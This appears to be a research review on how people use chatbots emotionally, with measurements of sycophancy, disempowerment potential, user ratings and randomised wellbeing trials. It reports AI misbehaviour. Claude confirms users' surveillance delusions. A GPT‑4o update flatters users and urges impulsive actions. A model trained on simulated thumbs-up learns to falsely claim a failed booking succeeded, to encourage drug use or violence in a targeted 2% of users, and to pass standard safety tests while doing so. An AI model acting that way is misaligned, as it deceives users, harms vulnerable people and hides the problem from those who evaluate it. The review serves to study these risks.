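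OpenAI's attachment figures, 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users, allow a rough estimate of something similar. According to Chatterji and colleagues, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. If one flagged message is enough to flag a user, flagged users send an average of about five flagged messages a week (0.03% × 26 / 0.15%). The inputs are heavily rounded and come from different months, but the result suggests that even these users mostly talk to ChatGPT about other things.

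The length of the period measured also matters. If 0.15% of users show signs of attachment in any given week, the share over a whole year could be 0.15% if they are always the same people, or 7.8% if they are different people every week. A developer would probably want to respond differently to a lasting problem in a small group than to brief episodes in many people's lives.

False alarms also accumulate when analysts count people instead of messages. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 50,000, it adds only 0.002 percentage points to the share of messages flagged. But someone who sends 26 messages a week has 26 chances to be wrongly flagged, so the classifier would wrongly flag about 0.05% of such users every week. That would be most of the 0.07% that OpenAI reported for psychosis or mania.

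Counting messages instead of conversations gives more weight to long conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an analysis of WildChat data, found that conversations about health, relationships and personal reflection tended to run longer than requests for translations or images. If 2% of conversations are emotional and they are twice as long as the others, they contain 3.9% of the messages. Chatterji and colleagues report shares of messages, but they took only one message from each sampled conversation, so their 1.9% is probably closer to a share of conversations.

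The measured share of emotional use can vary greatly with the definition, even for a single product. OpenAI's researchers have estimated that 0.03% of ChatGPT messages show heightened attachment, 1.9% concern relationships and personal reflection, and 11% fall under "Expressing." Emotional use also differs between products. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from October and November 2024, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* found most emotional cues three to ten times as often in voice chats as in text. Anthropic cautions that apps built for companionship or roleplay may look very different from Claude.

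### What averages hide about heavy users

The observational part of *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, examined which users have emotional conversations. It compared random users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", meaning anyone who had been among that mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Automated graders checked more than 3 million conversations for up to 25 cues, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling someone by a pet name.

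The researchers then ranked about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English. For most cues, the majority triggered the grader in less than 1% of their conversations or not at all. In the top tenth, a few people triggered it in more than half of their conversations. These were all exceptionally heavy users, so the ranking can't show how many ordinary users behave this way.

Heavy use is also distinct from attachment. In a November 2024 survey with 4,076 replies, power users were only slightly more likely than the random group to consider ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups did not. For about 400 respondents, the researchers had enough English conversations to compare with the survey answers. Those who called ChatGPT a friend had more emotional cues in their chats, which is some evidence that the graders detect something real. However, respondents chose to take part, and the survey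 appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode had launched only on phones.

The study also followed power users for up to three months. Emotional cues stayed level or became less frequent for most of them and increased for a minority. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or events in people's lives had caused the increases. The randomised trial they ran alongside the study was better suited to answering that question.

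Anthropic did not analyse individual users in its 2025 study, so its figures can't show whether a few people also account for much of the emotional use of Claude.

When a few people account for most of the emotional use, the average can fall even as their emotional use rises. Suppose 1,000 users each have the same number of conversations. For 950 of them, 0.5% of conversations are emotional, and for the other 50, half are. The average is 3.0%, which is far from any user's rate. A year later, ten of the heavy users have gone from 50% to 80%, and 200 new people have joined who resemble the 950. The average has fallen to 2.8%, so a developer who tracks it would conclude that emotional use was declining, even though the number of users above 75% had risen from zero to ten.

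A person's chat history can also reveal a need that single replies don't. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) analysed 187,093 conversations donated by 766 people in the US, UK and Canada, who also filled in a standard questionnaire on depressive symptoms. Among people with at least moderate symptoms, an average of 5.7% of conversations were about mental health, compared with 3.1% among everyone else. The people with these symptoms also had a larger share of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% against 9.7%).

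ChatGPT nevertheless pointed the two groups towards professional help about equally often in conversations about health, at 16.9% and 16.0%. Sehgal and colleagues argue that someone who repeatedly seeks support may look ordinary in each exchange and stand out only across a history of them. They can't tell whether ChatGPT made anyone better or worse, because the questionnaire covered only the previous two weeks and people who already felt low may have brought more of their troubles to ChatGPT.

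### Warmer language at the end of a chat

Anthropic's 2025 study also reported that people sounded slightly more positive at the end of emotional conversations than at the start. Claude rated the user's language on five levels, from very negative (−1) to very positive (+1). The study compared the user's first three messages with the last three, and included only conversations with at least six user messages.

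Scores on this scale can rise without anyone feeling better, because people usually start by describing what is wrong and then move on to what to do about it. In the bakery example, Ewa would open with the rent increase and her fear of causing a seizure, then ask for a shorter second paragraph. Her language would go from negative (−0.5) to neutral (0), even though her rent and her worry about Tomasz hadn't changed. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that the way conversations naturally progress could produce this pattern.

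The minimum length may add to the effect, because it excludes people who gave up in frustration after two messages. People also tend to seek help when they feel especially bad, so many would have felt somewhat better half an hour later even without Claude. Agreement can cheer people up too, as when Claude tells a man that his sister is in the wrong. Claude resisted the user in fewer than 10% of these supportive conversations.

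What people write is a weak indicator of how they are doing, even over a much longer period. Sehgal and colleagues tried to predict from months of people's ChatGPT conversations who had at least moderate depressive symptoms. Their best model scored 0.591, where guessing scores 0.5. Comparing three messages with another three is therefore unlikely to reveal much more.

Anthropic makes no claim of lasting emotional benefit, but it calls the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring. That is reasonable for the average conversation, but a small average rise could still include a minority of people who became steadily more hopeless as they talked. Anthropic also deliberately left out delusions and extreme patterns of use, where a spiral seems most likely. To find out whether the conversations helped, researchers would need to ask people how they felt days or weeks later and compare them with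 similar people who had not talked to Claude.

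## Do users approve of conversations that may harm them?

Developers seldom ask users weeks later how a conversation turned out, but some users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the time. Sharma and colleagues found that these ratings were higher than average for conversations that looked likely to harm the user.

### What the study counted as harm

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland (reality distortion) or pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife when she doesn't hold that view (value judgement distortion). Or she might run short of time and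 submit an assistant-written public comment that misstates her position (action distortion).

A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did afterwards. The researchers therefore mainly rated disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls the prescription and knows more than the patient, so the potential for harm exists even if the doctor behaves well. They counted a case as "actualised" only if the chat contained signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message that Claude wrote.

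They also rated four "amplifying factors", which aren't harmful in themselves but might make harm more likely. These were treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it, and vulnerability, such as a bereavement or a mental health crisis.

### How often Claude's conversations carried the risk

The main sample was 1,499,397 conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out those with nothing relevant in them, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates, as shares of all conversations:

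| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
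| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Action distortion potential is the most common of the three kinds at the mild and moderate levels and the least common at the severe level, where the user hands over many decisions across different parts of life. Ewa, who asked for three changes before she used Claude's message to Tomasz, would be far below that level.

The boundaries between levels are blurry. One person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, and Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time. The study's figure of more than 95% agreement counts any rating within one level of the human's as a match. Some conversations flagged for authority projection also showed the reverse of what the researchers were looking for, because the user had told Claude to call them "Master".

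The risk varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, as did roughly 5% of those on health and 5% of those on society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of the sample. The risk also rose with each amplifying factor.

Sharma and colleagues applied the rates to an assistant with 100 million conversations a day. Each day, it would have about 76,000 conversations with severe reality distortion potential, about 17,000 with severe action distortion potential, and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. These figures give only a sense of scale, because the volume is an assumption and the researchers expect rates to differ between providers. At such low rates, false alarms can also distort the estimates a great deal.

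In most of the risky conversations, users asked for what Claude gave them. Reality distortion most often came from sycophantic agreement. In one severe cluster, users described ordinary events such as technical glitches as evidence of surveillance, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" over 30 to 50 or more exchanges. Value judgement distortion mostly consisted of Claude judging people's character, often that of a partner it had never heard from. Action distortion mostly consisted of Claude writing complete scripts, with details as specific as how many hours to wait before sending a romantic message.

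Signs of actualised reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, compared with 0.018% for action distortion. The researchers found no actualised value judgement distortion, but they could have detected it only if a user mentioned it in the same chat.

### What users' ratings showed

Sharma and colleagues studied approval using 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up in 79.8% of them. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than this, and the researchers report that the pattern was consistent across topics.

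The higher ratings don't prove that users preferred the distorting replies. The analysis matched each rating to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Timing could also explain part of the gap, because the study compared flagged conversations with the average for the whole period. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, while flagged conversations became more common, so a larger share of them came from months with higher ratings. If, for example, 2% of conversations were flagged up to March 2025 and 6% after that, the flagged ones would have a thumbs-up rate of about 81% even if users rated them exactly like other conversations from the same month.

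Approval fell well below average when the chat contained signs of actualised action distortion. Part of this drop follows from how the measure is defined, since regret is one of the signs. The study reports the same drop for actualised value judgement distortion, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers had found no real example to test the grader for it.

Conversations with actualised reality distortion were the exception, with an above-average thumbs-up rate. Most users in these conversations still held the false belief, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of it. Unlike users who regret sending a message, users who don't know they were misled have no reason to give a thumbs-down, so a high rating is no evidence that this kind of conversation went well.

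### The increase during 2025

Flagged conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June but staying below 10%. Signs of actualised reality distortion reached about 1% in August and then fell part of the way back.

Part of the rise came from people rating more conversations about subjects such as mental health and relationships. But rates also rose within the riskiest topics, so the change in topics can't explain all of it. The increase began around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to those models alone, because it built up over several months instead of jumping at the release.

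They can't rule out that users became more open or that different users started leaving ratings, but they think it less likely that people's lives had got worse. Better models could also raise the flagged share by giving users fewer technical failures to complain about. For example, if 30 of 1,000 rated conversations are flagged and 200 of the others are complaints about broken code, the flagged share is 3%. If the code starts to work and those 200 users stop leaving ratings, the share rises to 3.75% (30 of 800) with no change in the risky conversations.

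The study also compared each topic's monthly popularity with its monthly rate of flagged conversations. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. These correlations are weak evidence that users are drawn to risky conversations, since any two quantities that both rise over the same 14 months will correlate.

### A preference model's view of the same behaviour

Few developers train only on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which reply people would choose. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

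Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 synthetic conversations, each ending at a point where the next reply could be distorting. The researchers instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 to validate users and tell them what to do, had it answer each conversation, and kept the 360 conversations that most reliably produced disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each of the 360 without those instructions, and an automated grader marked the replies that supported the distortion.

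The test then used best-of-N sampling, which takes N replies and keeps the one with the highest preference score. A larger N simulates stronger training pressure. The share of disempowering replies among those kept changed little as N grew, which suggests that the preference model neither strongly favoured nor strongly penalised them.

This result is milder than the thumbs data suggests. It still matters for training, because a reward that neither favours nor penalises a behaviour doesn't train the assistant to stop it. However, the grader sometimes gave different marks to replies with no apparent difference, and this noise could hide a real preference in either direction. The prompts were also chosen to be difficult and don't represent ordinary use.

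In one published example, a user has a report due, hasn't eaten by 1 p.m. and asks Claude to "just decide for me". Both replies tell the user to eat now and then go back to the report. The first only gives orders, which the study classed as supporting disempowerment, and the preference model scored it 0.838. The second adds that the user knows their own body and work best, and it scored −0.139. If these scores work like those in the Bradley–Terry formula, the model predicts that people would choose the first reply about 73% of the time.

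### People may have good reasons to defer

Letting someone else decide may be reasonable, for example when a tired, hungry person with a deadline needs lunch. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they say that deference is not disempowering in itself. But their scales include it whether or not the person would stand by the decision to delegate. They define action distortion potential as the delegation of value-laden actions, and value judgement distortion potential as the delegation of moral judgements.

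This is more of a problem because the study's approval figures combine moderate and severe cases. In the December sample, 98% of the conversations in the combined group for action distortion were moderate. The moderate level covers people who repeatedly ask "what should I do" about significant but separate decisions, a question people have long asked friends, relatives and priests.

A related objection is that outsiders decide what counts as distortion. The researchers hold that each person must discover their own values, yet Claude judged from a transcript whether someone's values were at risk, usually without knowing what those values were. A woman whose family expects her to seek advice before any big decision might see asking for it as an expression of her values, while someone else could see the same chat as a loss of independence.

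The objection is much weaker for reality distortion. An assistant that treats a technical glitch as proof that an intelligence agency is following a user has made an error, regardless of the user's values. The approval result is therefore most worrying for false beliefs, and hard to interpret for advice and scripts.

Asking people later whether they still endorsed the decision would help with the doubtful cases. The study has a little such evidence from users who came back and wrote "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. But users who were happy with Claude's message had less reason to return and mention it, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often people regret deferring.

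Anthropic describes the pattern as people "voluntarily ceding" their agency and Claude obliging. It concludes that less sycophancy would help but not be enough, and recommends user education and safeguards that respond to patterns across a user's conversations. Sharma and colleagues presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

### The GPT‑4o update that users liked

The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how user approval can enter training and also mislead the people who check the result. The update combined a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

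An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points above the candid one. With weights of 80% and 20%, training favors the candid reply by 0.4 points (0.8 − 0.4). With weights of 60% and 40%, it favors the flattering reply by 0.2 points (0.8 − 0.6), even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

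Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, as did the user trial. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Some expert testers had doubts, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive results over the testers' impression.

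The company began the release on 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions but user trials looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases and promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

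OpenAI said in its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people come to regret. It would help less for the users in Anthropic's data who adopted false beliefs, since they may stay satisfied as long as they hold those beliefs.

### Experiments in training for approval

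Researchers had described this danger before either episode. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct, to earn thumbs-up from users simulated by language models. They trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated model, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

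The model almost always behaved well at first but learned harmful strategies within a few rounds. In one setting, it had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and the simulated user couldn't see the failure. Admitting the error earned poor ratings, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted to hear that such behaviour was fine.

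Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy setting willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Even if it gave all of that 2% harmful replies, the overall rate of harm would rise by only 2 percentage points. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

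The remedies tested were unreliable. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by bringing up the weather at their destination. Harmful behaviour in Gemma‑2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also increased after training.

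These results all depend on simulated users whom the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. The experiments show what training can do with such feedback, but they don't measure how many real people would give it.

A later experiment, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested a related question with real people, though it was not a replication. It trained two versions of a small Llama model on ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbot replies in 2023. One version learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also adapted to each individual. Two years later, 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, talked to both versions without knowing which was which. They also talked to an ordinary Llama model and one that had a description of the user in its instructions.

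People preferred the two versions trained on ratings, which were also more sycophantic, wordier and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Adapting to individual users added surprisingly little, so pooled ratings were enough to produce the shift. Kirk and colleagues did not report the lies or targeted encouragement seen in the 2024 simulations, and they trained once on old ratings instead of repeatedly on new ones.

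They also repeated the whole experiment with GPT‑4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the models in much the same order as the real users did, but they predicted individual choices poorly and talked about different subjects. This is reason for caution about the exact behaviours in the 2024 study, since its simulated users may reward things that real people would not. The real participants' sessions lasted 52 minutes on average, so their preferences were also short-term judgements.

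## What have randomised trials found about wellbeing and reliance?

People's preferences after an hour of chatting are a poor guide to how they will feel a month later. Usage data can't show how an assistant affects their wellbeing either, because people choose how much they talk to it. In a randomised trial, researchers assign versions of the assistant by chance. If 200 of 1,000 participants have recently lost a job, about 100 of them will be in each of two equal-sized groups, and influences that nobody measured will also be roughly balanced. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the assignment is the likely cause.

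Trials also include questionnaires before and after use, which chat logs lack. But randomisation supports conclusions only about what the researchers assigned, and participants still choose much of what they do in a trial.

### The OpenAI–MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial alongside OpenAI's study of voice users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 981 people who talked to ChatGPT, running GPT‑4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person to talk about anything they liked, a daily personal prompt (such as reflecting on what they were grateful for), or a daily impersonal prompt (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).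 Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people.

The questionnaires measured loneliness (scored from 1 to 4), socialising with family and friends (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life (1 to 5). Participants were moderately lonely at the start, with an average score of 2.22. Their average dependence score after the first week was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale.

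Compared with text users, people with the neutral voice finished 0.04 lower on loneliness and 0.07 lower on dependence. For the engaging voice, the differences were 0.03 and 0.11. People with personal prompts finished 0.03 higher on loneliness than those who talked freely, but 0.06 lower on dependence. The published p-values imply rough 95% intervals, the ranges of true effects that fit the data reasonably well:

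- neutral voice and loneliness: −0.07 to −0.01
- engaging voice and dependence: −0.17 to −0.05 at the widest
- personal prompts and loneliness: just above 0 to 0.06
- personal prompts and dependence: −0.10 to −0.02

These effects are small. The largest, read as points on the scale, is about 15% of the standard deviation between participants.

The figures for voice are also hard to interpret because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent, and being assigned to voice or text affected that time. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and engaging-voice users 6.16. The adjusted figures compare people who spent the same amount of time, but six minutes is typical for an engaging-voice user and long for a text user, so these people probably differ in other ways. An unadjusted comparison would favour voice less, since people who spent more time finished more dependent. The coefficient for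 time was 0.10. If that is per minute, the extra 1.8 minutes would add 0.18 to the dependence score and turn the engaging voice's advantage of 0.11 into a disadvantage of 0.07.

Daily use ranged from about 1 minute to almost 28 minutes. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, socialised less and showed more problematic use. The researchers did not randomise time spent, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for later events. For example, someone whose partner left in the second week might have felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

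Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly overall, but holidays or the season could explain this. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* gives the number recruited as 2,539, so only 39% finished. Randomisation makes the groups similar at the start, but they may not stay similar if different kinds of people drop out of each.

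Automated graders found empathetic replies in 47% of ChatGPT's text messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. But in the adjusted questionnaire results, text users scored highest for loneliness and dependence. A developer who had only the transcripts would have missed this and might have concluded that text was best for users.

### Following a chatbot's advice

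The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested what people do with a chatbot's advice. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 UK adults to each have one 20-minute conversation with GPT‑4o. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. The researchers followed up two to three weeks later, and about 95% of participants responded.

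By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, which had also received suggestions. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice. Nobody checked these reports, and some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

The advice did not make people measurably happier than a chat about hobbies did. Luettgau and colleagues combined several questionnaires into one wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At follow-up they scored 0.02 lower (−0.07 to 0.04), so the gap had nearly disappeared.

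People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but this was equally true of the hobby group. The researchers couldn't assign anyone to follow advice, and people already determined to change may be more likely both to follow it and to feel better.

The researchers also varied the chatbot's access to personal details. The share of people who followed its advice was 77.7% with access and 73.6% without. Wellbeing at follow-up was slightly higher with access than without, but still no higher than in the hobby group.

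The trial used a safer chatbot than the public had, because an automated grader checked every reply for harmful advice and the system replaced any that it flagged. A later manual review found that 0.09% of all replies might have been harmful. Without the filter, these would have reached 22 participants.

### Making an assistant seek a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a second trial by the Institute and the University of Oxford. The trial varied how strongly an assistant tried to form a bond with its user. A relationship-seeking assistant is warm and humorous, shows interest in the user, and may claim feelings or experiences of its own.

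They controlled this with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, and the researchers found a direction v in which those numbers move as replies become more relationship-seeking. They then changed the activations h at one layer of the model:

h′ = h + λv

The model, Llama‑3.1‑70B, behaves as usual at λ = 0. Positive values make it warmer, and negative values make it more formal and distant. In tests, the style set by λ persisted when users asked for a different one, whereas users can get a chatbot to drop a personality that its developer set with written instructions.

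The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five values of λ from −1 to 1. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 90% stayed to the end. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

On scales from 0 to 100, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than the distant ones (95% interval 5.4 to 9.5) but no more helpful. The gap in engagement ratings fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, partly because people came to find the distant versions more engaging.

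By contrast, participants were more attached to the relationship-seeking versions. Each week, they rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished. This rating was 6 points higher for relationship-seeking versions, and the gap widened over the month. At the end, people who had used those versions were also 5.8 points (3.2 to 8.5) more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

The relationship-seeking versions did not improve participants' wellbeing. The difference in emotional health, a combined score for mood, anxiety and depression, was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The difference in social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Participants still preferred these versions and became more attached to them. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences in single sessions,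 when these versions are most appealing.

Attachment was strongest at λ = 0.5, and people liked the most intense version less. This matters for ordinary products because the researchers estimate that a typical model released in 2025 behaves like λ = 0.28.

The researchers classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence because they liked the model less over time but became sadder when each week's conversations ended. That figure alone isn't evidence of dependence. Liking fell for 41% of participants and sadness rose for 68%, so 28% would have shown both by chance if the two trends had been unrelated. The randomised comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version of the model instead of a distant one, one more person showed the pattern.

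As a behavioural measure, the trial also let participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. On average, users of the relationship-seeking versions were not significantly more likely to do so, partly because many users of the most distant version also said goodbye.

### Sycophancy and tools built for wellbeing

Steering Llama towards relationship-seeking also made it more sycophantic, so Kirk and colleagues' results could partly reflect flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested sycophancy more directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). They assigned 1,364 US adults to a version of GPT‑4o that affirmed their views, a neutral version, one that challenged them, or no AI. The three AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks.

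People who used the sycophantic version finished less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with others. They were also more inclined to take personal problems to their assistant, relative to friends and family. The satisfaction result came from an exploratory measure, and the prompts described situations in which users might be making a mistake, where flattery could do more harm. The main results compare the sycophantic version with the neutral one, so they show the effect of flattery but not the effect of using an assistant at all. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

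None of these trials tested a chatbot designed to improve wellbeing, so null results from general assistants can't rule out benefits from one. For example, the chatbot in Flourish, the app described in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), suggests coping strategies and encourages students to spend time with other people.

Very short trials can look encouraging. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) compared five-minute chats on emotional topics with journaling and reported that the chats improved happiness, but it measured happiness only in the moment.

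Another trial compared a GPT‑4o agent with journaling as a way to reflect on one's career, first with students and then with a national online sample. According to *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), which analyses the data, people who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. We can't tell from a commitment score whether this was a harm or whether they had found good reasons to think again.

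These trials mostly measured feelings and attitudes and did not measure loss of skill. A trainee bookkeeper who relied on a chatbot until she could no longer find errors in her accounts might report high satisfaction throughout. To detect the loss, researchers would have to randomise who can use the chatbot for several months, then take it away and give everyone the same accounts to check.

### Assigned and chosen use

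Outside a trial, people choose whether to talk to a chatbot, and that choice seems to affect what they get from it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. They then randomly assigned each person a partner for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of preference.

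People who wanted the AI and got it rated the conversation higher than people who talked to a human, but those who wanted a human and got the AI mostly did not. An automated grader found no difference in how empathetic the AI's replies were to the two groups, so the difference in ratings probably came from the participants. A trial that assigns chatbots to everyone may therefore underestimate how much willing users enjoy them.

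Being assigned to talk to the AI still made people more likely to want an AI for future conversations of this kind. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect appeared both in people who had originally wanted the AI and in people who hadn't.

Google DeepMind tested personalisation by randomly assigning 992 people to five daily conversations about relationships with an assistant that remembered earlier chats, one that had their answers to a survey, or one that had no information about them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, attribute the changes in how close and useful the assistant seemed mainly to repeated exposure, and less to personalisation. However, every group had the same exposure, so that conclusion comes from comparing earlier days with later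 ones, not from random assignment. When the researchers read conversations from a pilot, they noticed the model heightening users' emotions and rewrote its instructions to prevent this, so the trial tested a calmer assistant than the one they started with.

| Trial | Participants and length | What researchers randomised | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 completers, 28 days | Text or voice; type of topic | Small differences in loneliness and dependence; no group without a chatbot |
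| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302, one chat, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Advice or hobby chat | More advice followed; no lasting difference in wellbeing |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | Degree of relationship-seeking; topic; memory | More attachment; no gain in wellbeing |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364, three weeks | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or none | Sycophantic version: lower social satisfaction, same time with others |
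| Shi and colleagues | 944 analysed, one five-minute chat | AI or human partner | AI rated better only by those who chose it; more people then wanted AI again |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992, five days | Two kinds of personalisation, or none | Perceptions changed mainly with repeated use |

### How far the results apply

Participants in all of these trials spent little time with chatbots. The average participant in the OpenAI–MIT trial talked to ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours in total. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had weekday conversations for a month, which add up to between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes. Some people spend that long with a chatbot in one evening, and the trials could not have detected harm that depends on months of such use.

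Most of the researchers also paid their participants by the hour and told them when to talk. Payment keeps people in a trial who would otherwise have dropped out, which makes the comparison fairer. But it also hides whether a chatbot's design leads people to quit or to stay up all night talking, and those decisions may be an important part of the design's effect on them.

Averages can conceal serious harm to a few people. Suppose that relationship-seeking lowered the emotional health of 1 participant in 100 by one standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else. The average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations, well inside Kirk and colleagues' interval of −0.05 to 0.05. Luettgau and colleagues checked for individual harm separately and found that about 6% to 8% of people got worse by a clinical standard in every condition, including the hobby group. This result is reassuring about a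 single filtered conversation, but it can't be extended to vulnerable people in long, unfiltered ones.

Most of the trials tested GPT‑4o or Llama‑3.1, which developers have since replaced with newer models. The size of an effect may well differ in a model that behaves differently. Shi and colleagues ran their experiment first with GPT‑4o and then with the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 and found the same pattern, which is some evidence that the direction of an effect can carry over from one model to another.

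### Which findings have been repeated

The trials most consistently found that talking to an assistant makes people more willing to turn to it again. Shi and colleagues found this in two experiments and in new data from the OpenAI–MIT trial, where preferences shifted from people towards AI when the conversations were personal. The trials of relationship-seeking and sycophancy found related shifts, which were larger for the versions users found more appealing.

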